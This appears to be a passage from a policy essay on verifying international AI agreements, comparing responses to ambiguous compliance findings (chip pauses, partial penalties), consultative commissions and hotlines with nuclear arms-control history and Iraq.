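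Inspections would make sabotage less likely to hit the wrong target. A government that expected its rivals to act on suspicion would have its own reason to let them inspect, even without a treaty. This reason is stronger than any Iraq had after 1998, if the rivals would accept a finding that cleared the government.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues suggest steps for handling inconclusive evidence, from requesting clarification to imposing a partial penalty. These steps differ in which questions they could resolve.

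| Step | What it could settle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Mistakes and innocent anomalies | A violator can invent an answer |
| Investigate one site, company or group of staff | Whether closer checks find more evidence | Costs time and money |
| Use more intrusive checks | Doubts that a yes-or-no test cannot resolve | May expose code or training methods |
| Pause the suspect's chips | Whether declared clusters are still breaking the rules | Expensive, and does not affect hidden clusters |
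| Apply part of a penalty | Nothing about the facts, but it deters repeated small breaches | Also punishes innocent states |

A focused investigation could use more random samples, extra analysts or new technical tests. Baker and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspectors' practice of re-counting a plant's whole inventory when they find a discrepancy. They note that the expense gives the inspected party a reason to keep its records in order. Such an investigation would have worked badly in Iraq, where the records no longer existed, so an investigator could have searched for years without resolving anything. An investigation therefore needs a rule for when to close, for example that a question lapses after an agreed set of checks unless new evidence turns up.

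More intrusive checks on AI seriously threaten confidentiality. Baker and colleagues note that a test returning even a few kilobytes, rather than a yes or no, might reveal an algorithm. Letting the other side read the code would give up confidentiality altogether.

Precautionary pauses cost less than people may expect. At the rental price Baker and colleagues use, $2 an hour for one high-end chip, pausing 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $144 million, before counting delays and lost customers. A large company could survive that once but would be much less willing to accept pauses every few months, so false alarms must be rare. A pause is also easier to reverse than bombing or sanctions, because the parties can end it the day the suspicion clears.

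Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a state from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish fully. If each finding had a 30 per cent chance of being a real breach, it would draw 30 per cent of the full penalty. A state with five such findings in a year would receive 1.5 times the full penalty, while an honest state with one unlucky finding would receive 0.3. This is a reasonable way to discourage cheating if honest states have far fewer anomalies than cheating ones. If they don't, they will start to feel, as Iraq did by 1998, that they will be punished the same whatever they do. Inspectors would need several years of records from ordinary data centres before they could set a fair penalty.

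### Consultative commissions and hotlines

Clarification works best when the two sides already have somewhere to talk. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts, an idea from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a body, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972. Later that decade, the Soviets complained there that shelters the Americans had put over missile silos during construction blocked the view of Soviet satellites, and the Americans changed the shelters.

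The commission did less well with a real violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space until 1989, when they admitted the breach. A commission can clear up misunderstandings if both states want to, but when one side is lying, the other mostly gets a record of the lies. That record is still useful, as UNSCOM found with Iraq's declarations.

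A hotline is faster but provides even less evidence. According to the Survey Group, senior Iraqis repeatedly told UNSCOM's leaders between 1994 and 1998 that Baghdad wanted to talk to Washington and could be its best friend in the region. Saddam later complained that the Americans would not listen. They had little reason to believe him, and a direct telephone line would not have changed that.

One side can also refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The AI incident channel the two governments have discussed would have the same weakness. Each side should be careful about treating silence as a sign of guilt, since the other government's officials might still be finding out what happened.

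Sabotage makes it likely that one side will blame the other for an accident, and hotlines are most useful for clearing up this mistake. A government whose largest training run had just failed could ask its rival about it before retaliating. The rival would deny sabotage whether or not it was responsible, so the denial alone would be weak evidence. But it could offer a way to check, such as having a few experts from both sides examine the failed machines together.
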